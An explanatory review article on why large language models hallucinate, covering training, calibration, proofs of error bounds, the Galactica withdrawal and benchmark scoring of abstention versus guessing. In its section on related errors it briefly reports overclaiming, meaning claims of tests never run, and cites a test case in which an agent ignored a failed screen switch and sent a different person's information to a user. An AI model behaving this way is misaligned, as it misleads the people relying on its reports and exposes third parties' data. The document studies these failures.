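# Hallucination and the Reliability Limits of Large Language Models in Science and High-Stakes Work

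## What hallucination is and how language models produce it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using statistical patterns from a very large body of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their output is fluent and often correct, but it sometimes contains a false statement that reads just like the true ones around it, such as a wrong date or a reference to a legal case or scientific paper that does not exist. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. Hallucinations have occurred since the first large language models and persist in the newest ones. They matter most in work where a reader relies on the answer and cannot easily check it, as in science, medicine, law and government.

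### How a language model writes

A model works with tokens, chunks of text about as long as a short word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

$$P(\text{passage}) = P(t_1) \times P(t_2 \mid t_1) \times P(t_3 \mid t_1, t_2) \times \cdots$$

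Here $t_1$ is the first token, $t_2$ the second and so on, and the bar means "given".

The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, divides into stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, so that it gives higher probability to the text that people wrote. Nobody labels the sentences true or false, so the model is trained to predict a confused forum post in the same way as a careful encyclopedia entry.

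Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

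Developers then build the model into a larger system. This commonly includes retrieval, in which software fetches documents or search results and adds them to the model's input along with the question. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that retrieval helps a great deal when the answer is in a document, but much less when it depends on the current state of a program or web page. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, lists ways that retrieval can fail even when it supplies documents: passages may be on topic but lack the needed fact, documents may contradict each other, and the model may overlook relevant material in the middle of a long input.

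An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A false statement can do more damage in an agent because each step's output becomes the next step's input. A model that makes up a fact in one step can base its next search on it, and the search results may then seem to confirm it.

### A question about a birthday

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. They told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

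The prompt specifies the form DD-MM, so two digits are by far the most likely continuation. Training text is full of dates, and a large model can learn the rules of their form from examples, so it almost always produces a day up to 31, a hyphen, and a month up to 12. But no rule connects a person's name to a birthday, so the model can only get the birthday right if it was in the training text, preferably many times. Einstein's was, but an obscure person's may have appeared once, in an obituary, or never. In that case the probability spreads over many dates, the software picks one anyway, and "15-06" looks no different from an answer with overwhelming support.

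OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, illustrates the problem with photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled pictures. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, it would keep making errors however good it became, because the pictures don't show when the pets were born. The same reasoning explains why large models rarely misspell words but do invent details about little-known people.

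The model could have answered "I don't know", and post-training could in principle make that the usual reply to such questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing instead. Suppose two models are each asked for 365 birthdays they have no information on. The first gives a random date every time and on average gets one right and 364 wrong. The second answers "I don't know" every time and scores zero. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks the first model higher, because its 364 false dates don't lower its score. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the one that guesses. The paper also proves lower bounds on the errors of base models, but the argument about scoring does not depend on them.

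### Abstention and calibration

Abstention means that a model gives a response such as "I don't know" instead of an answer. This avoids a false answer but doesn't supply the missing information. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has missed a button on a web page. If the agent reports that it is unsure how to proceed, the report contains no false claim, but the task is still not done.

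To abstain at the right times, a model needs some measure of its own reliability. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A model can be well calibrated without much knowledge. If it has no information about a person's birthday, it could give each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. It would be perfectly calibrated, but the date it prints would still be wrong 364 times out of 365. The reader never sees these probabilities, so the model's uncertainty stays hidden unless training has taught it to express low confidence in words.

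OpenAI rejects the idea that only very large models can avoid hallucination. For example, a small model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in Māori, while a model with a little ability has the harder job of estimating which questions it can answer correctly.

### Where hallucination ends and other errors begin

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states confidently. This definition excludes gibberish, which misleads nobody, and wrong answers that the model plainly marks as guesses. Some authors define the term more broadly. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, defines hallucination as any false information a model outputs.

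In an ordinary reasoning mistake, a model starts with correct material and makes an error along the way, as when it copies the right figures from a table but adds them up wrongly. Someone who checks the working can find that error, but an invented birthday has no working to check. Some errors are harder to classify. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Kalai and colleagues count this as a hallucination that contradicts the user's prompt, but it happens because the model receives tokens rather than letters. Writing the word out letter by letter avoids that problem, whereas no reasoning can recover a birthday that was never in the training text.

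Unfaithfulness to a supplied text is a separate matter, although "hallucination" first meant something close to it. Liu and colleagues trace the term to machine translation research, where it described output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be checked against it. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a source text, the standard became real-world facts. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps both standards, under the names "factuality" and "faithfulness". Some researchers would reserve "hallucination" for a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align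 with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts this definition.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is correct about the world but an error by the standard of the passage. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless readers know what the evaluators compared the answers with. A summary that adds a true fact missing from its source is unfaithful but contains no falsehood. If a summary reports that a company beat its forecasts when the article says it missed them, the summary is both unfaithful and a hallucination.

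Liu and colleagues propose a general test for hallucination. The evaluator specifies a reference (a document, a database, the state of a web page), which part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence if sources conflict. An output is a hallucination if it makes at least one claim that is false according to that reference. Specifying these things is useful for anyone who designs a benchmark. But the paper is inconsistent about bluffing. Its formal test would count a confident wrong birthday whatever the cause, while its discussion excludes cases where training has pushed a model to sound sure despite internal signs of doubt. Those cases are central for Kalai and colleagues. It seems better to judge by the output, since the reader is misled either way and can rarely find out what happened inside the model.

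Overclaiming is when a model reports success, checks or findings that its own work does not support. The report may be false, as when the model claims to have run a test that it never ran, or it may only exaggerate a real but modest result. In agents, overclaiming can result from a hallucination. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of agents, describes an agent that was supposed to leave a private chat with a user named Mike and open another. The screen showed that the switch had failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and sent a different person's information to Mike. If the agent had then reported that the task was done, it would have been overclaiming as well.

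To deceive deliberately, a system would have to contain the correct information in some usable form and produce the false statement because it would mislead. A single false answer cannot establish that. Repeating the question helps a little. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts, that suggests it did not contain the correct date. A consistent wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned a common error from its training text.

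The term "hallucination" is now too well established to replace, but it has many critics. A model perceives nothing, so the comparison with human hallucination is loose at best, and the computer scientist Mary Shaw has objected that the word makes plain errors sound like quirks of a personality. Some prefer "confabulation", the psychologists' term for filling gaps in memory without meaning to deceive. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses that word more narrowly, for arbitrary answers that change from one attempt to the next. The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue for "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. The evidence that models are indifferent in this way is mixed. Researchers have found signals inside models that help predict whether an answer is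 right, which is some evidence against indifference, but training can still produce a model that answers regardless of those signals.

### Galactica, November 2022

Hallucination became a public issue in science shortly before ChatGPT appeared. On 15 November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientists, with a public demo. In the accompanying paper, *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) described their aim as a single neural network for scientific tasks. They trained the model on a curated collection that included 48 million papers, and marked the citations in the training text so that it could suggest a reference for any passage. They reported that it did this better than search-based methods, and they used it to recommend missing citations for their own paper.

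They also acknowledged that information stored in weights is less reliable because a model may blend items together. They chose to test how well a model could do using only its weights, but noted a strong case for adding retrieval later.

Scientists who tried the Galactica demo soon found that it mixed real and invented information. According to Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*, it credited real authors with papers that do not exist. Gizmodo reported that it generated a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found that the answers he got were wrong or biased but "sounded right and authoritative". A published paper usually turns up in many places, so rarity in the training text cannot fully explain the invented papers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that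 a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Meta took the demo down on 17 November 2022 but kept the models available to researchers. Its staff gave different reasons for the withdrawal. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, said that the vitriol on Twitter had distressed the team. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the company had wanted to make sure nobody was misled into using it. She said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models, but the interview includes no figures. She blamed its reception on people treating a research experiment as a product that would write their papers. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, also hallucinated, as OpenAI acknowledged at the launch, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

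### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Anecdotes like these show that hallucination happens, but not how often or why. A mathematical proof can establish that every model of a certain kind must make errors, though not how many a particular product makes. Benchmarks measure that on a fixed set of questions with known answers, and their results apply only to those questions and that way of scoring. Experiments can identify causes because they change one thing at a time, such as access to search. Trials with doctors, patients or lawyers test whether people notice the errors or act on them.

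In science, auditors can check the reference lists of published papers and estimate how many invented citations got past authors and reviewers. Researchers can also test AI systems that do research themselves by checking whether the reported results hold up. Court rulings and incident records document real harm in particular cases, but they cannot yield a rate, because nobody counts the uses that went well or the errors that went unnoticed. Threat reports on cybercrime and studies of false news cover people who misuse models on purpose, and examine how much unreliability hinders them. Measurements of agents on long tasks show how much work a model can finish before an error spoils it. Forecasts of general AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, extrapolate from such measurements, and researchers can test only the forecasts' assumptions until the predicted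 dates arrive.

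## Mathematical arguments about whether false output is unavoidable

Researchers have tried to prove in two ways that language models must produce falsehoods. Statistical proofs start from how developers train a base model and derive a minimum error rate for certain kinds of fact. Computability proofs cover any computer program that answers questions, regardless of how it was trained, and show that every such program gets some questions wrong. Some papers of each kind have "must" or "inevitable" in their titles, but the proofs establish less than those words suggest.

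### Why good prediction produces false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, start from a conflict between predicting text and writing it. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone's predictive text works well if it suggests "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna". But if the same software writes whole sentences of this kind from its own probabilities, nearly all of them will be false, because no rule determines what a particular person ate for lunch. Pre-training optimises a model for prediction, but people then use it to write.

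Kalai and Vempala's proof assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods and that each document states at most one such fact. They assume error-free text to show that bad data cannot be the whole explanation for hallucination. Real training text is full of errors, so real models should usually do worse than the proof suggests. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real models could also do better, for instance if documents that contain several facts make a model less likely to invent one.

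Kalai and three coauthors later extended the theorem to all kinds of errors, to models that respond to prompts, and to training text that sometimes includes "I don't know". Three of the four worked at OpenAI.

### From writing answers to classifying them

The extended proof compares writing answers with an apparently easier task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. They divide all plausible answers into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and the task is to decide which set an answer belongs to. Half of the test items are valid answers, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and the other half are errors drawn at random from $E$.

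Any base model can serve as a classifier for this test. It gives every answer a probability, so one can accept an answer if its probability is above $1/|E|$ and reject it otherwise, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The theorem then links the two tasks:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err$_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more possible wrong outputs than right ones, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

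The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The errors share half of the test equally, so each has a probability of $1/(2|E|)$ there. Each error the classifier accepts is therefore at least twice as probable in the model's output as in the test.

Now suppose the classifier rejects valid answers that make up 30% of real text. These answers make up 15% of the test, so rejecting them adds 15 percentage points to the misclassification rate. A calibrated model also produces low-probability answers about 30% of the time. Valid answers can account for very little of that 30%, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each low-probability answer has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors, which is again about twice what the classifier's mistakes add to its misclassification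 rate.

The bound can be very close to a model's actual error rate, as it is for birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, no classifier can do better than chance, so err$_{\text{iiv}}$ is about one half. For questions about such people, the bound is then $1 - 2/364 - \delta$, or about 99.5% minus $\delta$. A model that guesses every date with equal probability is wrong 99.7% of the time.

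### The calibration condition

The term $\delta$ is a weak form of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces answers that it rates above the threshold and how often those answers occur in real text. If these answers make up 60% of the model's output but 50% of real text, $\delta$ is 0.1.

Pre-training pushes this gap, $\delta$, towards zero. Developers train the model to minimise the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over real text, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives to a passage $x$. Suppose one multiplies the probabilities of all above-threshold answers by a common factor and rescales the rest so that the total is still 1. Kalai and colleagues calculate that $\delta$ is exactly the rate at which the training loss changes as that factor moves away from 1. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so training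 has not reached a minimum. The argument applies to any model that can make this adjustment, whether or not it writes one token at a time.

A model can avoid the errors implied by the bound if it gives up calibration. Horokh and Rizzo analyze a model that always responds "I don't know". It makes no errors, although as a classifier it rejects nearly every valid answer. The inequality still holds because $\delta$ is close to 1. A model that only repeats sentences from error-free training text also makes no errors, but it assigns no probability to true sentences it has not seen, so it predicts new text badly.

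For this reason, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala had already warned that their theorem "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". As evidence that real models behave as the theory predicts, both papers reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The plots fit the theory, but they come from multiple-choice questions with four options, where calibration is much easier than in free text.

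### Facts that appear only once

Calculating the bound requires knowing how many facts the training text leaves out. A method that originated with Alan Turing and was published by I. J. Good in 1953 estimates this from the text itself. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only specimen of their species in the net. The method estimates a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet caught. This is because, if the naturalist picks one of the 1,000 at random, the chance that its species is missing from the other 999 is exactly 200 in 1,000, and the next catch is in nearly the same position. Statisticians call the total probability of everything not yet seen the missing mass.

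Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts that follow no pattern. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method gives a model for which

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

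where $\min_c |E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. In their example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, so one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The correction terms matter if the sample is small. With 100 million training examples about birthdays, these terms reduce the 20% to about 18%, before any allowance for miscalibration. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum is under 8%, and with ten thousand, the formula gives no minimum above zero.

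In this argument, the errors fall on people whose birthdays are missing from the training text altogether. A model could memorise every birthday that appears once, and these singletons only indicate how many others are missing. Kalai and colleagues prove that the bound is nearly the best possible by describing a calibrated model that recalls every date in its training text and picks one at random for everyone else. That model also abstains, but only as often as the training text does for each question. Since people rarely write "I don't know when she was born", a model that imitates them rarely does so either.

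### Why models invent references

The singleton rate cannot explain why Galactica invented papers. Published papers usually appear in many places, so few would appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites tends to be listed on its authors' CVs and in several competing indexes.

Kalai and Vempala suggest that models make up references because their capacity is limited. A model may have far more weights than there are papers in the world, but those weights also have to store everything else. If this is right, letting the model consult a database of references would help, even if the database were built entirely from the model's own training text.

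The later paper fits such cases into the same inequality. If no model of a given design can classify answers well, none can write them well, however much data it has. The paper's example is a trigram model, an older type that predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model has to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". It uses only the last two words, "out of", so the probability it gives to "her mind" is the same for both sentences, as is the probability it gives to "his mind". At least half of its completions are therefore wrong.

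This proves that a poor model can cause errors even when no data are missing, but not that limited capacity produces invented references in a modern system, which is many orders of magnitude larger than a trigram model. Neither paper tests that explanation on references, so it remains a plausible conjecture.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

None of this explains why hallucinations persist after post-training, when developers could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that reward guessing, as in the example of the 365 birthdays. If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero otherwise, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, while abstaining scores zero.

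"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores each response from 1 to 10. The grading instructions could still lead it to score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the result. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points, then answering earns on average

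$$p - L(1 - p)$$

This is positive if $p(1 + L) > L$, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold

$$t = \frac{L}{1 + L}$$

For a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 3/4. A model that is 80% sure gains on average $0.8 - 3 \times 0.2 = 0.2$ points by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses $3 \times 0.3 - 0.7 = 0.2$ points. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Turned round, the formula is $L = t/(1 - t)$. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but this is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

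Some exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers this way. According to Horokh and Rizzo, Anthropic used an evaluation in 2026 that subtracted one point for each error. That penalty still rewards a guess with a 51% chance of being right, which would be far too low for a drug dose.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, which sets a confidence threshold for answering. They want this done in the main benchmarks rather than in separate hallucination tests. When the prompt states the threshold, the best policy is always to answer if the chance of being right is above it and to abstain otherwise. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model outscores a bold one only when the penalty is heavy enough, and developers have no agreed standard to aim for.

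The algebra is correct, but it describes a test-taker that maximises its score and does not show how much benchmark scores shape post-training. Kalai and colleagues concede, in their summary for OpenAI, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The effect has to come through developers who select and train models with those scores in mind. The conclusion that much of the blame lies with benchmarks the whole field shares is also convenient for a developer. The causal claim needs more experimental evidence than their own test on four models.

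### Proofs from computability

The statistical results concern facts that follow no pattern and models that imitate text. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) try to prove a much more general limit, one that applies to every model a computer can run. They use diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor introduced to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Write the models in a list, and the possible questions in another. Then define the correct answer to question 0 as the opposite of what model 0 answers, the correct answer to question 1 as the opposite of what model 1 answers, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

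| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | yes |

Every model is wrong at least once, on the question shown in bold in its row. If the construction returns to each model infinitely many times as it goes down the endless list of questions, every model is wrong infinitely often. More training doesn't help, because the list of models can include the model at every stage of its training. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations by, for example, writing out its reasoning. A model that checks its own work is still a program, so the same argument applies to it. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument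 to models that choose their words at random, by defining the correct answers to exclude the model's most probable output.

The weakness of these proofs is that they define the "truth" to contradict each model in the list, and nothing suggests that real-world facts follow this pattern. This invented truth is also computable, since a program can run model $i$ on question $i$ and return the opposite answer. That program answers every question correctly, but it is not in the list.

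This also means that a program cannot generate a list of all programs that always answer. If it could, the program that computes the truth would be in the list, and its output would have to differ from itself. Xu and colleagues stay within that limit because they prove the result for lists that a program can generate, and then for any single model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) incorrectly treats a list of all computable models as one that a program can generate.

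An older result provides questions whose answers don't depend on the model. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that some kinds of yes-or-no questions are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every question of that kind correctly. The best-known example is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Imamura (2026) notes in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* that any model that must answer yes or no to every such question will sometimes be wrong. This seems a better basis for the claim of inevitability than a truth designed to defeat the models, although few users ask a chatbot such questions.

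### Whether these errors can be made negligible

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) reply to the computability results by arguing that errors may be infinite in number yet still very rare. In the slides *Hallucinations are statistically negligible*, Suzuki describes those results as claims about the worst case.

The two positions are compatible. If all possible questions are ranked by how likely people are to ask them, some finite number at the top covers all but one in a million of the questions people ask, because the probabilities add up to 1. A program that stores the right answer to each of these top-ranked questions would fail no more than once in a million uses, even if it got the infinitely many others wrong.

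The computability results therefore don't explain the errors people meet in practice. Birthdays, court cases and journal articles are finite in number, and a large enough table could hold them all. But this shows only that a low error rate is possible, since somebody has to supply the right answers. More training text helps, though perhaps slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. Where that is true of facts, the missing mass doesn't shrink as the training text expands, and a calibrated base model keeps hallucinating at the same rate.

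### What abstention costs

The computability proofs also depend on treating "I don't know" as a failure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* presents a dilemma in which a model either refuses and is incomplete or answers and hallucinates. These outcomes are very different for a user. A model can avoid every hallucination by always abstaining, so the important measure is how many questions it can answer without ever being wrong.

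Imamura proves a limit on that number. In a formal theory of arithmetic strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. No program that always gives a response can say yes to every provable statement and no to every disprovable one, even if it is free to abstain on the rest. Its "yes" answers would form a set containing every provable statement and no disprovable one, and logicians have known since the 1950s that no program can compute such a set. A program that may run forever can succeed by searching through all possible proofs until it finds one that settles the question. But on statements with neither a proof nor a disproof, it never stops, so it never answers "I don't know".

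How much coverage a system must give up to avoid false output depends on the subject. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is decidable, so a program can in principle answer every question about it correctly. Imamura adds that this does not establish whether a real language model will.

Kalai and colleagues review statistical work on a related trade-off. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, and later Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas, showed that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples either produces some invalid output or fails to produce the full range of valid output. A developer can make a model more reliable by narrowing its range of answers, but the theorems don't establish how much range a particular product would lose.

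### Systems with retrieval and further training

The statistical minimum applies to a base model that answers from memory and is asked questions about as often as they appear in its training text. Deployed systems have had post-training, many can search, and their users' questions need not match those frequencies.

Post-training can raise $\delta$, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate, possibly to zero, but the actual error rate need not fall. An overconfident model, for example, is miscalibrated and may be wrong far more often than the bound requires.

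Retrieval supplies facts that the weights lack, so the missing mass of the training text no longer sets the minimum hallucination rate. Wang and colleagues count it as one of two "escape routes" from their impossibility results. For tasks in which the model is given a source document, Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for hallucination, because if a checker can compare the output with the source, the system can discard any output that fails the check. Such errors do occur, so their cause must be something other than missing facts, such as a poor model. Retrieval also does not remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing useful, a test that marks answers only right or wrong still rewards an invented answer over "I don't know".

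Even for base models, some terms in the inequalities are hard to measure. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over facts instead of words, and they acknowledge that computing it is infeasible for many models because each fact can be stated in so many ways. The theorems also don't account for how extensive or harmful an error is, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely invented.

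## Benchmark measurements of how often models are wrong

The theorems give a minimum error rate for an idealised model. Evaluators use benchmarks to measure how often real models are wrong. Closed-book tests ask for facts from memory, while grounded tasks supply a text that the model must keep to. Multi-turn tests ask several questions in one conversation. Developers also test their models on prompts like those their customers write. Error rates differ greatly across these tests, partly because evaluators divide the number of errors by different totals.

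### Three error rates from one result

Take the results reported for Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, on a set of factual questions. It answered 46.9% correctly and 26.5% wrongly, and abstained on the other 26.6%. These figures give three error rates:

- As a share of all questions, 26.5% of its responses were wrong. This is how often asking a question leads to a false answer.
- As a share of attempted answers, the figure is 26.5 / 73.4, or 36%. This is the chance that an answer is wrong once the model has given one.
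- As a share of the questions it did not get right, the figure is 26.5 / 53.1, or 50%. This is how often the model gave a false answer when it lacked the right one.

Any of these can be called a "hallucination rate". The last one is the easiest to misread, because it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 10 wrongly and abstains on 30. It gives a false answer on 10 of the 40 questions it doesn't get right, a rate of 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it still gives 10 false answers, but now out of 20 failures, so the rate doubles to 50%.

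### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes this third rate for its closed-book test, AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed unsuitable ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the revised question specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team also tried the questions on leading models to check that the questions were hard.

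The model has no search or other tools. Its instructions are to give only the answer, and to say if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model then compares the response with the reference answer. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, the reference answer is 24.8. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. It counts a response that expresses uncertainty as not attempted.

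If $n$ is the number of questions, $c$ the number of correct answers and $i$ the number of incorrect ones, the three published measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{n} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{n-c} \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{n}$$

Partial answers and abstentions do not change the net score. A wrong answer subtracts one point, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50%.

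In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced this test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

Top scores rose quickly on the first version of the benchmark. At its launch in November 2025, even the best models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. These scores were low partly because the team had chosen questions that models of that time found difficult. Before the version changed, Artificial Analysis listed a top score of 44, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

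### Knowledge and restraint

As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. The difference between the two figures means that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it does not answer correctly.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, when it runs at medium effort. (The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.) Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that at high effort its accuracy is 58% and its hallucination rate is 11%. The table compares it with three other models. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

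| Model and effort | Correct, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

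Opus 5.5 and Argon have nearly the same net score, but Opus 5.5 gives many more correct answers and roughly eight times as many false ones. Argon fails to fully answer about half of the questions, which makes it less useful as a source of facts but much safer for someone who cannot check its answers.

The ranking therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer lost three points instead of one, Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon would be almost level, at between 42 and 44 points. With a nine-point penalty, which corresponds to answering only when at least 90% sure, Argon would lead with about 29 points and Fable 5.2 would fall to about −29. This calculation assumes that the models would behave the same way under a heavier penalty. The test's instructions don't mention a penalty, and a model told of one might abstain more.

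Among models with downloadable weights, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. On version 1.1 of the test, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model can have a low rate without knowing much if it usually abstains when it doesn't know the answer. A model that abstained on every question would get a net score of zero, which would have ranked fourth when the test launched.

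A model that guesses less may give fewer correct answers, because some guesses turn out to be right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's accuracy on the first version of the test was 50%, five points below that of Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Less guessing may explain the gap, but Argon may also know fewer of the facts tested, and the scores alone cannot separate the two explanations.

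Fable 5.2's entry is labeled "Default Fallback", which means that another model answers some of the questions that Fable 5.2's safety rules stop it from answering. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened with the earlier Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' main index, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis included the substitute's answers in the score, which is reasonable for measuring the product that customers use but makes the score less informative about what one model knows.

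### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA, an older closed-book test that OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. A grading model marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's plain-language article on why models hallucinate uses SimpleQA to compare two of the company's smaller models. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

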